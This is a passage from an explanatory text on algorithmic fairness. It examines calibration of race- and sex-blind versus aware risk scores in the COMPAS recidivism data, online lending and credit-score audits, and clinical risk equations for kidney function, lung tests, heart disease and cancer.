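Plečko and Bareinboim also applied their test to COMPAS. They assumed a court would permit differences due to age and sex, but not the direct effect of race or its indirect effect through criminal history and the current charge. Race had no detectable direct effect on reoffending, but being non-white directly raised predicted reoffending by 6 percentage points, give or take 3. The indirect effect was about 5 points for reoffending and 8 points for predicted reoffending. They conclude that the predictions violate legal doctrines against discrimination.

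This conclusion is too strong, at least for the direct effect. COMPAS does not use race as an input, so its predictions can depend on race only through other information, such as answers about poverty or work that are missing from the public data. In this analysis, a "direct" effect is whatever the recorded variables don't explain. A court that permitted questions about poverty or work might find no violation.

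The method also assumes that no hidden factor distorts the estimated effects, for example by influencing both the attribute and the outcome. It further assumes that the analyst has correctly identified which variables the attribute affects. Researchers can sometimes relax the first assumption by calculating a range for each effect instead of a single number. But they can't use data like those of Hardt and colleagues to tell which of two diagrams is right.

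Under stronger assumptions, a calibration test can show whether a score is counterfactually fair, meaning that a person would have received the same prediction if they had belonged to a different group. Anthis and Veitch (2023) prove in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to sufficiency in some situations, for example when a bank's data cover only its own customers, and people's finances and group both influenced whether they chose that bank. In an experiment with altered census data, a counterfactually fair model had a calibration gap of 0.004 when the data were selected in this way and 0.22 when selection depended on the outcome instead.

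The equivalence holds only if group membership has no causal effect on the outcome and no variables are independent by coincidence. A designer can easily violate the second condition on purpose. For instance, a score that assigns each person their group's average outcome is calibrated in every group, but a person's score would change to the new group's average if their group changed.

It can also be unclear what it would mean for a person to belong to a different group. Anthis and Veitch give the example of Bob, a black defendant whose file covers his neighbourhood, jobs and past arrests. To imagine Bob as white, one could suppose that his parents were white, or that his grandparents were. He might have grown up in the same mostly black neighbourhood or in a mostly white one. Each version of Bob would have a different file, and a score could treat the actual Bob the same as one version and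 differently from another.

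## Audits of lending and criminal justice scores

In real data, nobody knows in advance whether race or sex would still help predict an outcome once a score has used everything else on record. If it would, a score that omits it is miscalibrated for some group, barring coincidence. US lenders must leave race and sex out of their scores, and COMPAS leaves out race, so researchers can check loan and arrest records for this miscalibration.

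### A test based on profits

Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, audited a US online platform where software approves and prices personal loans. The platform gave them records of 79,251 three-year loans from 2019, with every monthly repayment and every variable its risk model used. It also supplied 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023.

The law bars lenders from asking applicants for such loans about their race or sex, so the platform estimated both. It used surnames and addresses to calculate the probability that a person was black, white, Hispanic or Asian, and first names to do the same for gender. In most of the analysis, someone with a 70 percent probability of being black counts as 0.7 of a black borrower.

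According to Coots and colleagues, most audits of automated lending simply compare approval rates or prices between groups, although a gap may reflect real differences in creditworthiness. Some researchers therefore adjust for recorded risk factors first. For example, *New research reveals widespread bias, inefficiency in credit scoring and mortgage lending* (Bennett, 2025) describes a study of US mortgages from 2018 to 2023. Online lenders had smaller racial gaps in denials than large banks, but they charged approved minority borrowers higher rates. Coots and colleagues see two problems with adjusting for risk factors. Auditors may overstate or understate discrimination if they lack some of the lender's variables. If they have all of them, they will find that race has no effect on a race-blind model's decisions, because applicants with identical inputs always get the same decision.

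They instead used a test that the economist Gary Becker proposed. If a lender estimates risk correctly and charges each borrower accordingly, loans to different groups should be about equally profitable. Suppose a lender wants to earn 8 percent on a one-year loan and thinks the borrower has a 10 percent chance of repaying nothing. It must charge 20 percent interest, since 0.9 × 1.20 = 1.08. If 12 percent of such borrowers default in one group and 9 percent in another, the lender earns 5.6 percent on loans to the first group and 9.2 percent on loans to the second. A low return from a group therefore suggests that the lender has underestimated the group's risk.

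Default rates alone wouldn't show bias in lending, because infra-marginality can make them differ between groups even when every risk estimate is right. Comparing profits avoids this problem as long as the lender prices every loan to earn the same expected return.

Coots and colleagues measured profit by the internal rate of return, the annual interest rate at which the repayments exactly cover the amount lent. They pooled each group's loans into a single stream of monthly payments.

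| Group | Default rate | Average interest rate (APR) | Annual return to the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 13.4% | 20.2% | 7.7% |
| Hispanic | 12.4% | 20.3% | 8.3–8.8% |
| White | 10.7% | 19.4% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Asian | 10.6% | 19.1% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Men | 11.8% | 19.7% | 8.3% |
| Women | 10.5% | 19.6% | 9.1% |

Men and women paid almost the same average rate, although men defaulted more often. Black and Hispanic borrowers also paid almost the same rate, although black borrowers defaulted more often. By this test, the lender's prices favoured men over women and black borrowers over Hispanic borrowers.

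### Risk aversion and shopping around

A lender that dislikes risk will demand a higher return from riskier borrowers, so unequal returns needn't indicate a mistake. This lender set a target return for each loan that rose with the share of the principal it expected to lose. Its average targets for black borrowers and for men were among the highest, and it lost larger shares of the principal on their loans. If its estimates had been right, these loans should have earned slightly more than the others, so risk aversion makes their lower returns harder to explain.

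Another possibility is that black borrowers and men are better at shopping around and accept only cheap offers. Coots and colleagues fitted a model that predicts a loan's return from its size, its interest rate and the borrower's estimated risk, and used it to predict returns if every approved applicant had accepted the loan they first asked for. The gaps remained. This is a large extrapolation, since only about 15 percent of approved applicants accepted an offer. However, the acceptance rates also count against the shopping explanation for race, because black applicants accepted 16 percent of the time and white applicants 13 percent. The rates by gender fit the explanation slightly better, at 14 percent for men and 15 percent for women.

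The lender might also have charged more to people who seemed willing to pay more. Coots and colleagues don't count this as a rival explanation, because it would be a form of discrimination that the test should detect.

The test can't detect every form of discrimination. A lender could turn away Black applicants at random and charge the rest correctly, and its returns would still look normal. The audit therefore supports conclusions about the lender's prices, but not about whom it refused.

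### Rebuilding the lender's score

To find out whether wrong risk estimates caused the gaps, Coots and colleagues wanted to compare the lender's scores with actual defaults. The lender withheld its scores, so they trained their own blind model on the same variables. They used XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, and scored each borrower with a version of the model trained without that borrower's loan.

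The blind model was well calibrated for white, Asian and Hispanic borrowers, but it clearly underestimated the risk of black borrowers. Black and Hispanic borrowers both defaulted more often than white borrowers. The lender's variables accounted for the difference for Hispanic borrowers, but for only part of it for black borrowers. The model was calibrated for men and slightly overestimated the risk of women.

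The rebuilt model might differ from the real one, so the researchers also compared borrowers who paid the same interest rate. The lender charged more when it estimated a higher risk, so the rate is a rough substitute for the hidden score. At any given rate, black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women defaulted less often than men. An outside regulator could run this check without the lender's model or its input data.

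Coots and colleagues then trained an aware model by adding the estimated probabilities of race and gender. Its scores matched the default rates of every group, but its overall accuracy was about the same as the blind model's. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a random borrower who defaults has a higher score than a random borrower who doesn't. The AUC was 0.665 for the blind model and 0.667 for the aware model, a difference well within the uncertainty of each estimate.

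Errors in a small group barely affect an average. If the blind score is two percentage points too low for black borrowers, who make up about a tenth of the sample, this adds only 0.00004 to the average squared error. Correcting the error also barely changes the AUC, because most pairs of borrowers belong to the same group, and shifting a whole group's scores together doesn't change the order within it. A lender that judged its model only by overall accuracy would have no reason to look for the miscalibration.

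### Who would gain from the aware model

Coots and colleagues estimate that approval rates under the aware model would fall by about 3 percentage points for black applicants and by 0.5 points for men. They would rise by 1.5 points for women and by about 1 point for white, Hispanic and Asian applicants. Average interest rates would rise by 0.8 points for black borrowers and 0.3 points for men, and stay about the same for everyone else. On a three-year loan of $8,700 at about 20 percent, an extra 0.8 points costs roughly $130 in interest.

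The change would remove a price difference that creditworthiness doesn't explain, but it would do so by charging black borrowers more. It would also be illegal under current fair lending law.

The aware model uses guesses about race, so its effects would differ among members of the same group. A black borrower with a surname more common among white people, who lives in a mostly white district, would get little of the upward correction. A white borrower in a mostly black district might get much of it. The audit uses the same guesses to define its groups, so it can show only that the aware score is calibrated by estimated race, not by actual race. Some of what the model learned from these guesses may also reflect neighbourhood rather than race. The platform couldn't estimate race for about 15 percent of borrowers, or gender for 17 percent.

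The default rates come only from one lender's borrowers, so they don't show how either model would have performed on applicants the lender refused. Coots and colleagues expect similar miscalibration at other lenders, but they warn that its size and direction may vary.

### Credit scores with recorded race

In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) avoid several of these limits. They linked credit bureau files to census and tax records for over 25 million people, so they could use each person's recorded race and didn't depend on a single lender's choices. They tested VantageScore 4.0, a widely used credit score that runs from 300 to 850 and excludes race, income, address and age.

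The score isn't a probability, so the relevant test is sufficiency. It failed by a wide margin. Among people in their late thirties and early forties with a score of 650, these shares fell at least 90 days behind on a payment during the next four years:

| Group | Share with a serious late payment |
|---|---|
| Black | 61% |
| Hispanic | 52% |
| White | 47% |
| Asian | 39% |

Including the information that race adds would widen the gap between average black and white scores from 100 points to about 130. As in the lending audit, a score that uses race would be worse for black borrowers.

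The score also fails the test for groups that no discrimination law covers. Among people with a score of 650, 54 percent of those whose parents were in the poorest fifth had a serious late payment, compared with 43 percent of those whose parents were in the richest fifth. The share was 55 percent for people who grew up in the fifth of counties with the worst repayment records and 43 percent for those from the fifth with the best. The score therefore misses facts about people's backgrounds other than race, and a score that used race would partly use it as a substitute for them.

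Bakker and colleagues estimate that income and wealth explain at most 10 to 35 percent of the gaps in late payment between groups. The credit score of a person's parents explains roughly a third. A lender could in principle use the parents' scores instead of race, though applicants might not think that any fairer. Coots and colleagues suggest that some borrowers also lack relatives or friends who could lend them money in a bad month, which credit files don't record.

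The racial difference in late payments at a given score is largest for people in their early to mid twenties. It narrows by age 30, as credit files accumulate history, and then stays about the same for the rest of life. This fits the theory that better information about individuals makes their group less useful for prediction, but it also suggests a longer credit history alone won't make the score sufficient.

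The score understates the average risk of black borrowers, but comparing people with the same outcome, rather than the same score, suggests a bias against them. Bakker and colleagues find that among people with the same later payment record, including those who paid every bill, black people had lower scores on average than white people to begin with.

### Studies that disagree

In 2022 the company behind VantageScore reported that the score showed no racial bias. The company didn't know anyone's race, so it used the racial make-up of people's ZIP codes. Bakker and colleagues reproduced the result and found that using ZIP codes was the main reason for it. Part of the problem is that averaging over racially mixed ZIP codes dilutes the gap between groups. Suppose the true rates at a score of 650 are 61 percent for black residents and 47 percent for white residents everywhere. The overall rate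 is then 56.8 percent in a ZIP code that is 70 percent black and 30 percent white, and 48.4 percent in one that is 10 percent black and 90 percent white, so a true gap of 14 points looks like one of about 8. Dilution alone can't reduce a gap to zero, so other differences between neighbourhoods probably helped to hide it.

The proxy in the lending audit is better than ZIP codes because it also uses surnames, but it has the same weakness. Coots and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated the racial gaps.

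Research on mortgages has produced mixed results. Bakker and colleagues cite two studies in which black borrowers fell behind on payments more often than white borrowers with similar scores, and one, by Blattner and Nelson, that found no such miscalibration among mortgage applicants. People who apply for mortgages have higher credit scores than the general population, so these studies provide little evidence about people with scores near 650.

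Evidence on sex is more limited. Bennett summarises a 2025 study of subprime borrowing by Zilong Liu and Hongyan Liang, who found that women's credit scores were 6 to 8 points lower than those of men with similar payment histories, debts and other risk factors. At the same score, women generally defaulted as often as men or less often. The scores were also slightly better at predicting men's defaults. In the general population, Bakker and colleagues found nearly identical average scores for men and women. The two findings are compatible because Liu and Liang studied a narrower group of borrowers, and because equal average scores would be a sign of miscalibration if women were less likely to default.

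### COMPAS by race and by sex

COMPAS scores in Broward County came much closer to sufficiency by race than VantageScore did. Corbett-Davies and colleagues report that 60 percent of white defendants and 61 percent of black defendants with a score of 7 had a new arrest within two years. The scores were not close to sufficiency by sex. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* reports that the rate at a score of 7 was below 50 percent for women and above 60 percent for men. Women with a score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5, and this gap of about two points held along the whole scale.

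*Fairness by Gender*, a teaching notebook by Allen Downey in Elements of Data Science, repeats ProPublica's calculations for men and women. The following figures come from the notebook and ProPublica's own tables. "Higher risk" again means a score of 5 or more.

| Group | Reoffended | Labelled higher risk | False positive rate | False negative rate | Reoffended after a higher-risk label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
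| Black | 51% | 59% | 45% | 28% | 63% |
| White | 39% | 35% | 23% | 48% | 59% |
| Men | 47% | 47% | 32% | 37% | 64% |
| Women | 36% | 42% | 32% | 39% | 51% |

COMPAS's error rates differ widely by race but hardly at all by sex, while its predictive values differ widely by sex but hardly at all by race. Someone who judges COMPAS by its predictive values should therefore accept how it treats race but object to how it treats women, and someone who judges it by its error rates should conclude the opposite.

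Downey calculates that giving men and women the same predictive values would require a cutoff of about 3.4 for men and about 6.8 for women. The false positive rates would then be 39 percent for men and 9 percent for women, and the court would miss 74 percent of the women who go on to reoffend, compared with 31 percent of the men.

### Why race and sex give different results

Base rates don't explain the difference. Black defendants reoffended about 12 percentage points more often than white defendants, and men reoffended about 12 points more often than women. But COMPAS reflected the racial gap much more than the gap between men and women. It labelled 59 percent of black defendants and 35 percent of white defendants as higher risk, compared with 47 percent of men and 42 percent of women.

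A blind score can differ between groups only if its inputs do. Black defendants in Broward County were more likely to have prior arrests, so the information COMPAS used already reflected much of the racial gap in rearrest. By contrast, *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* cites research from many jurisdictions in which women reoffended less often than men of the same age with similar criminal histories and drug use. A man and a woman with the same record then have different risks, but a score based only on the record is the same for both.

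That number is close to the men's rate because about 81 percent of the defendants were men. Most of the resulting error is in the estimates for women. A court that uses the score will detain some women while releasing men who are more likely to reoffend. If the court took sex into account, it could prevent the same amount of crime while detaining fewer people.

(It isn't entirely clear how COMPAS treats sex. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* calls it gender-neutral, but the earlier paper by Corbett-Davies and colleagues lists sex among its inputs. If it did use sex, it gave it too little weight for predicting rearrest in Broward County.)

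The figures for a score of 7 make the racial comparison look more exact than it is. ProPublica found that black defendants reoffended at higher rates in every risk category. The data also contain a mistake, which Barenstein (2019) found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* by counting defendants by assessment date. ProPublica's arrest data ran to the end of March 2016, so it couldn't follow people assessed after 1 April 2014 for two years. It dropped those who hadn't reoffended but kept 998 who had. This error raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36 to 45 percent overall, with increases at every score.

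Without those 998 people, 55 percent of black defendants and 49 percent of white defendants with a higher-risk label reoffended, a gap of 6 points instead of 4. Some of that gap could arise because more of the black defendants had scores of 8 to 10 rather than 5 to 7, even if the rates at each score were equal. False positive rates don't change, since they depend only on people who didn't reoffend. The comparisons by sex come from the same files, so their reoffending rates are probably too high as well. But Barenstein's correction would have to affect men and women very differently to remove a gap of 12 points.

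### Adding race to a retrained model

Corbett-Davies and colleagues built a model for Broward County that predicted violent rearrest with an AUC of 0.75, and adding race did not improve it. This suggests that race added little predictive information beyond age, sex and criminal history, which would explain why a score that omits race could be nearly calibrated across racial groups.

In the lending audit, including race and gender removed clear miscalibration but raised the AUC by only 0.002. The Broward County test sets, with about 1,000 defendants each, were too small to detect such an improvement reliably. An unchanged AUC is therefore compatible with a modest racial gap at each score. Flores and colleagues tested COMPAS for that gap more directly, using a regression, and found no significant one.

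*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* points out that if race adds no information once the other features are known, a model trained on enough data from white defendants alone would still predict accurately for black defendants. This could serve as another test, since scores that were systematically too low or too high for black defendants would show that race does add information.

Even if race adds no predictive information beyond the score, this wouldn't show that black and white defendants with the same score commit crimes equally often, because the data record arrests, not crimes.

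One county is also a narrow basis for a general claim about race and criminal risk. ProPublica describes a much larger study by Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp, who used the records of about 34,000 federal offenders to examine a different tool. Black offenders had higher average scores, but the researchers concluded that bias was not the reason.

### Which groups gain from calibration

Adding a protected attribute helps the groups whose risk the blind score overstates and hurts those whose risk it understates. In Broward County, it would lower women's estimated risk of rearrest. On the lending platform, it would lower women's estimated risk of default and raise that of black borrowers. It would change black defendants' estimated risk little, and any change would probably be an increase.

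The groups that gain may not be those that have suffered most from discrimination. In the credit data of Bakker and colleagues, the blind score consistently understates the risk of disadvantaged groups, whether they are defined by race, parental income or home county. Coots and colleagues mention similar results for the business credit scores of minority owners. A general policy of using any predictive attribute would therefore make credit more expensive for many people whom fair lending laws aim to protect.

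A policy could treat each attribute and each use separately. Northpointe sells a version of COMPAS for women, although Broward County didn't use it. Wisconsin uses gender-specific tools, and its supreme court upheld their use in *State v. Loomis* (2016). But each person has several attributes at once. On the lending platform, loans to women earned more than loans to men in every racial group, so the corrections for race and sex would have opposite effects on what a black woman pays. Whether she would pay more or less under the aware model depends on which correction is larger.

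## Clinical risk scores with and without race

US lenders must leave race out of their scores, but many clinical equations have long included it along with age, sex and test results. As hospitals and medical societies have begun to remove race, researchers have compared versions of the same score with and without it in the same patients. The versions with race are usually better calibrated, but it is much less clear how much patients benefit from this.

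### The case for removal

Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, compiled a partial list of 13 clinical tools that adjust for race, including these four:

| Tool | Effect of recording a patient as black | Feared consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure score | Lower predicted risk of dying in hospital | Less specialist care |
| Heart surgery calculator | Predicted risk of death in a low-risk bypass rises from 0.492% to 0.586% | Fewer operations |
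| Calculator for vaginal birth after a caesarean | Lower predicted chance of success | More repeat caesareans |
| Kidney function equations | Estimated function 16% or 21% higher | Later transplants |

The adjustments raise black patients' estimated risk in some tools and lower it in others. Vyas and colleagues worry about both, because a low estimate can make doctors less likely to refer a patient to a specialist, and a high one can make them less likely to operate.

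Vyas and colleagues mainly argue that racial differences in outcomes more often reflect "the experience of being black in America rather than being black itself". Developers added race to the equation because it correlated with an outcome, often without knowing why. An adjustment might make sense if race reliably tracked genetic differences, but there is more genetic variation within racial groups than between them. A doctor who assumes the adjustment reflects biology may accept a disparity as fixed when society could reduce it.

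Developers also chose race over other predictors. The study behind the calculator for vaginal birth after caesarean found that marital status and insurance type also predicted success, but the calculator uses neither. The racial categories are crude too, and doctors have no guidance on whether to apply both the black and Hispanic reductions to a patient from the Dominican Republic, or which kidney estimate to use for someone with a white mother and a black father. Vyas and colleagues want doctors to ask whether an adjustment rests on robust evidence, has a plausible causal mechanism and would relieve health inequities.

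Manski (2021), in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment*, argues that a risk assessment should predict illness as well as possible from what a doctor can readily observe, and rejects the demand that predictors also cause the illness. Manski accepts that data on patients' DNA and environments might make race redundant, and that many patients may take offence at its use. But they might still agree to it if the health benefits were large enough.

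The proof of group calibration supports Manski's view of prediction because it holds regardless of why a feature predicts the outcome. The reason still matters when doctors use a score on new patients. If race stands in for living conditions in the United States, an adjustment fitted there may be wrong in England.

### Changes to kidney, lung and heart equations

Doctors usually estimate the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), a measure of how fast the kidneys filter blood, from the level of a waste product called creatinine. Black people in the United States have higher average creatinine than white people, so one widely used equation multiplied black patients' estimates by 1.159. This could delay transplants, because American patients can't start accumulating waiting time until their GFR falls to about 20. A patient whose estimate would otherwise have been 18 got 20.9 if the doctor recorded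 them as black, so they didn't qualify until their kidneys got worse.

According to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*, a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended a race-neutral equation, and the US transplant network made its use compulsory for new registrations in June 2022. The network later told hospitals to backdate the waiting times of black candidates whom the old equation had delayed. HealthDay describes a 2026 study in which Khazanchi and colleagues examined 181,314 transplant candidates, 21,119 of whom had received this correction by June 2025. Those candidates gained an average of 1.7 years of waiting time, according to Boston Medical Center. The American Kidney Fund reports that the policy was associated with about five more transplants per 1,000 listings among black patients.

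Faster transplants don't show that the 2021 race-free equation is better calibrated. In a British study of people with diabetic kidney disease, *Histological and clinical phenotypes of diabetic kidney disease*, the equation underestimated GFR by an average of 7.6 units in black patients and overestimated it by 7.5 in South Asian patients.

An estimate of kidney function that is too low can get someone a transplant sooner, but it can also keep them from getting a full dose of chemotherapy. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* describes a simulation by Casal and colleagues, who used the records of 340 black patients from early drug trials. Removing the race term from the older equation raised by 61 to 163 percent, depending on the drug, the number of patients who would be ineligible for it or get an adjusted dose. The National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy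 organisations nevertheless want race-free estimates to guide decisions about medication too. McGovern (2026) reports in *From Equation to Equity* that US health systems have adopted the new equation unevenly.

Lung tests raise a different problem. Doctors compare the amount of air a patient breathes out with an expected value, which US devices reduced by 10 to 15 percent for black patients. A black woman who breathes out 3.0 litres when the unadjusted expectation is 4.0 reaches 75 percent of the expected value. If the device lowers the expectation by 12 percent, she reaches 85 percent and may pass as healthy. The lower value might correctly describe the average black patient, but if pollution or poverty has damaged many of those patients' lungs, comparing her with them makes the damage look normal. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* reports that a panel appointed by the American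 Thoracic Society decided in 2023 that doctors should not consider race when interpreting these tests.

The 2013 US equations for cardiovascular risk also used race. In Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), a doctor describes having to ask patients their race or guess it to finish the calculation. The American Heart Association's newer equations, called PREVENT, leave out race and offer an optional measure of social deprivation. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of US specialties and institutions have moved away from race-based tools. Singapore's 2023 score, however, still uses ethnicity, according to *Race and Ethnicity in Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction for Multiethnic Populations*.

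### Cancer models with and without race

Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, studied 4,230 patients who had surgery for colorectal cancer in a Southern California health system. They predicted whether the cancer would return within three years, which could help doctors decide how closely to monitor each patient. One model left out race and ethnicity, while another included them and let their effect vary with cancer stage. The researchers tested each model on patients whose records they had not used to fit it.

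The race-blind model was well calibrated overall but not for black patients. Its calibration slope for them was 1.51, where 1 is ideal, so it overestimated the risk of low-risk black patients and underestimated the risk of high-risk ones. Including race reduced the slope to 1.09.

The effect on decisions was mixed. Khor and colleagues used a risk cutoff of 5 percent, because missing a recurrence is much worse than an unnecessary test. Net benefit is the number of recurrences caught minus one nineteenth of the number of false positives, expressed as a percentage of the highest possible value.

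| Group | False positive rate, blind / aware | False negative rate, blind / aware | Net benefit, blind / aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 69% / 64% | 3% / 8% | 62.7 / 60.4 |
| Black | 65% / 75% | 8% / 7% | 72.5 / 70.9 |
| Hispanic | 70% / 76% | 12% / 9% | 65.2 / 66.2 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 64% / 82% | 10% / 2% | 65.7 / 67.5 |

Khor and colleagues conclude that including race made the model fairer by several measures. But it tripled the largest gap in false positive rates and lowered net benefit for both black and white patients. For Hispanic patients, monitoring everyone closely would have had a net benefit of 67.5, higher than using either model. These comparisons are based on small numbers. Only about 60 of the Asian and Pacific Islander patients had a recurrence within three years, so false negative rates of 10 and 2 percent correspond to about six missed recurrences and one,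 respectively.

Khor and colleagues fitted two models that made more use of race. One let race change the effect of every other feature, and the other treated each group separately. Both had a lower overall AUC, 0.73 instead of 0.75, and worse calibration. The researchers suspect that the smaller groups had too few patients to estimate so many separate effects.

Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, give a reason for using race that doesn't depend on biology, which is that the same entry in a medical record may be less informative for one group than for another. They studied 77,836 black and white adults in the southeastern United States, most of whom joined through community health centres. Among white participants, those who reported a family history of colorectal cancer had 74 percent higher odds of getting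 it within ten years. Among black participants, a reported family history made no detectable difference. Black participants were also less likely to know their family history.

A blind model has to treat a reported family history the same way for everyone. In this one, a family history raised the odds by 26 percent, which was too little for white participants and too much for black participants. The blind model also underestimated black participants' overall risk and overestimated white participants'. An aware model that gave family history a separate effect for each race was better calibrated for both groups. Black participants made up 69 percent of the study, 66 percent of the half that the blind model rated riskier, and 74 percent of the half that the aware model rated riskier. As in the lending audit, overall accuracy barely changed, with the AUC rising from 0.606 to 0.613.

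Zink and colleagues think under-reporting of family history is an important cause, but it can't easily explain the whole difference. Suppose a real family history multiplies risk by 1.8, 10 percent of people have one, and only half of them report it. The unreported cases would barely raise the average risk among people who report no history, so a reported history would still appear to multiply risk by about 1.7. Mistaken reports, differences in care, or chance must also have contributed. Whatever the cause, better family histories might make the race adjustment less useful.

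*Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model* (Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used about 3.3 million screening mammograms from 931,186 US women. Its model predicts advanced breast cancer, to help women decide how often to have mammograms and whether to have additional scans. Without race, the model predicted 61 percent as many advanced cancers as doctors found in black women screened annually, and 128 percent as many as they found in Asian women. With race, predicted and actual numbers matched in every group. The errors without race are more informative than this match, which is nearly guaranteed because a logistic regression with a separate term for each group reproduces that group's total in the data used to fit it.

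Those errors affected which women the model would flag for extra screening. Of the black women who developed advanced cancer with annual screening, the aware model put 75 percent in its intermediate-risk or high-risk categories, compared with 48 percent for the blind model. Among Asian women who developed it, the shares were 6 percent for the aware model and 17 percent for the blind model. Of all black women, the aware model put more than half in those categories and the blind model about a quarter. Using race would therefore find more black women who need extra screening, but it would also expose more healthy black women to false alarms and biopsies.

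### Why better calibration may bring little benefit

A better estimate helps a patient only if it changes what the doctor or patient does. Most corrections don't move a patient's estimated risk across a treatment cutoff, and when one does, the benefits and harms of treatment are usually nearly equal for that patient.

In an invented clinic, treatment does 1 unit of good for a patient who would otherwise get a disease, and 0.1 units of harm to every treated patient through side effects, expense and lost time. Treating someone with risk r therefore brings an average net benefit of r − 0.1, so, as with detention, the best cutoff equals the harm, here 10 percent. The blind score is two percentage points too low for all 1,000 patients in one group.

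| Blind score | True risk | Patients | Treated under blind score | Treated under aware score | Gain per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 600 | No | No | 0 |
| 9% | 11% | 100 | No | Yes | 0.01 |
| 15% | 17% | 300 | Yes | Yes | 0 |

The race-aware score corrects all 1,000 estimates but changes the treatment of only 100 patients. Without treatment, 11 of them would get the disease, so treating them does 11 units of good. The downsides of treating all 100 total 10 units, which leaves a net gain of 1 unit. Treating the 300 members at highest risk had already gained the group 21 units.

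More generally, let a blind score be too low by a small amount δ for a whole group, and let f be the density of the group's risks near the cutoff. A share of about fδ is then on the wrong side of the cutoff. These patients lose δ/2 each on average, so the total loss per member of the group is about

fδ² / 2.

Halving the error therefore cuts the loss to a quarter.

Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, found this pattern in three diseases. They made a blind version of each established aware model by averaging its predictions across races, weighting each race by its share of people with the same other features. If the aware model is right, as they assumed, this average is the optimal blind score. The benefits below are per 10,000 people, where one unit is the benefit of treating or screening one person who has the disease.

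| Disease | Same decision under both scores | Net benefit of blind score | Extra net benefit of aware score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular disease | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Breast cancer | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| Lung cancer | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

The scores that left out race were badly miscalibrated for some groups and underestimated black patients' risk of cardiovascular disease and lung cancer. But no racial group gained more than 17 units per 10,000 people from the scores that included race.

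An earlier study, *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023), compared predictions with actual cases of diabetes in a national health survey of about 18,000 adults. Its blind model was based on age and body mass index. Asian adults with a blind score of 1 percent fell below the recommended screening cutoff of 1.5 percent, even though about 2 percent of them had diabetes. Still, the blind and aware models gave the same recommendation for 84 percent of all Asian adults. If screening costs $100 in money and time, using the aware model instead of the blind one was worth almost $8 per Asian adult, $1.60 per white adult and about 5 cents per black or Hispanic adult.

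These averages understate the harm to the people who suffer it. The average gain across all groups, $1.50 per person, is $150 million for every 100 million people. In the invented clinic, the blind score leaves untreated 11 people who will get the disease. Their loss is large, and the average is small only because 89 others avoid an unnecessary treatment.

The argument also requires the cutoff to be where the benefits and drawbacks of treatment balance. When treatment is scarce, the cutoff may be much higher. Coots and colleagues calculate that if only people with a cardiovascular risk above 12 percent could get statins, the race-aware score would add about 80 units per 10,000 black patients, compared with a baseline of 533.

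When treatment is rationed, much of what one group gains from a choice of score may come at other patients' expense. Suppose a shortage raises the invented clinic's cutoff to 20 percent. A patient with a true risk of 21 percent and a blind score of 19 percent then misses a treatment worth 0.11 units. If the number of treatments is fixed, someone else gets that treatment. If that person's risk is 19 percent, they gain 0.09 units, so patients as a whole lose only 0.02. The choice of score then mainly affects who gets treated. The supply of donor kidneys is limited in this way, which is one reason a 16 percent adjustment could matter so much to black patients.

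Coots and colleagues add that a score that uses race could make errors worse if doctors miss a larger share of cases in one group. Even with accurate diagnoses, how groups rank can depend on which outcome the score predicts. Black women in the United States get breast cancer less often than white women, but their death rate from it is 40 percent higher. A calibrated score could therefore rank them below white women if it predicts getting the disease, but would rank them above white women if it predicts dying from it.

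### Replacing race with other information

If race stands in for unmeasured causes, measuring those causes should make including race in the score unnecessary, but common social measures haven't been enough so far. In the diabetes study, Coots and colleagues added income, health insurance, food security, family history and several body measurements to the race-blind model, and it remained miscalibrated by race. Zink and colleagues found that their results held after accounting for education, household income and insurance.

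The deprivation measure in PREVENT describes a patient's ZIP code rather than the patient, a weakness it shares with the ZIP code data in the credit studies. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* keeps race in its model partly for this reason. In that study, 36 percent of black patients and 21 percent of white patients had a cardiovascular event within three years. Removing race would lower the estimate for a typical black patient by only about 3 percentage points, so the model's other features already account for most of the gap.

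Designing a model for the patients it will be used on can also help. *Development and evaluation of cardiovascular disease risk prediction models* presents a model for people with type 2 diabetes that outperformed PREVENT in accuracy, calibration and fairness across groups, even without race as an input. Markers of kidney disease were among its most important predictors.

The most promising substitutes for race are better measurements of the body. Laboratories can estimate kidney function from cystatin C, a protein in the blood, as well as from creatinine. *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C*, a large English study, found that two newer equations that use only creatinine were less accurate for black patients than for white patients, but found no evidence of such a difference for any equation that included cystatin C. Removing the American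 adjustment for black patients from the older equations didn't significantly reduce their accuracy for black patients in England, so the adjustment may not have been useful there. Khor and colleagues mention that researchers have also replaced race in a calculator for urinary infections in children without making it less accurate for any group.

Genetic information could replace race where ancestry is the relevant factor. The US index of donor kidney quality marks down kidneys from black donors because they fail more often after transplant. Vyas and colleagues mention a proposal to use the donor's version of a gene called APOL1 instead, so that a black donor without the risky variants would no longer get a worse rating. They don't report whether this would make the index better calibrated.

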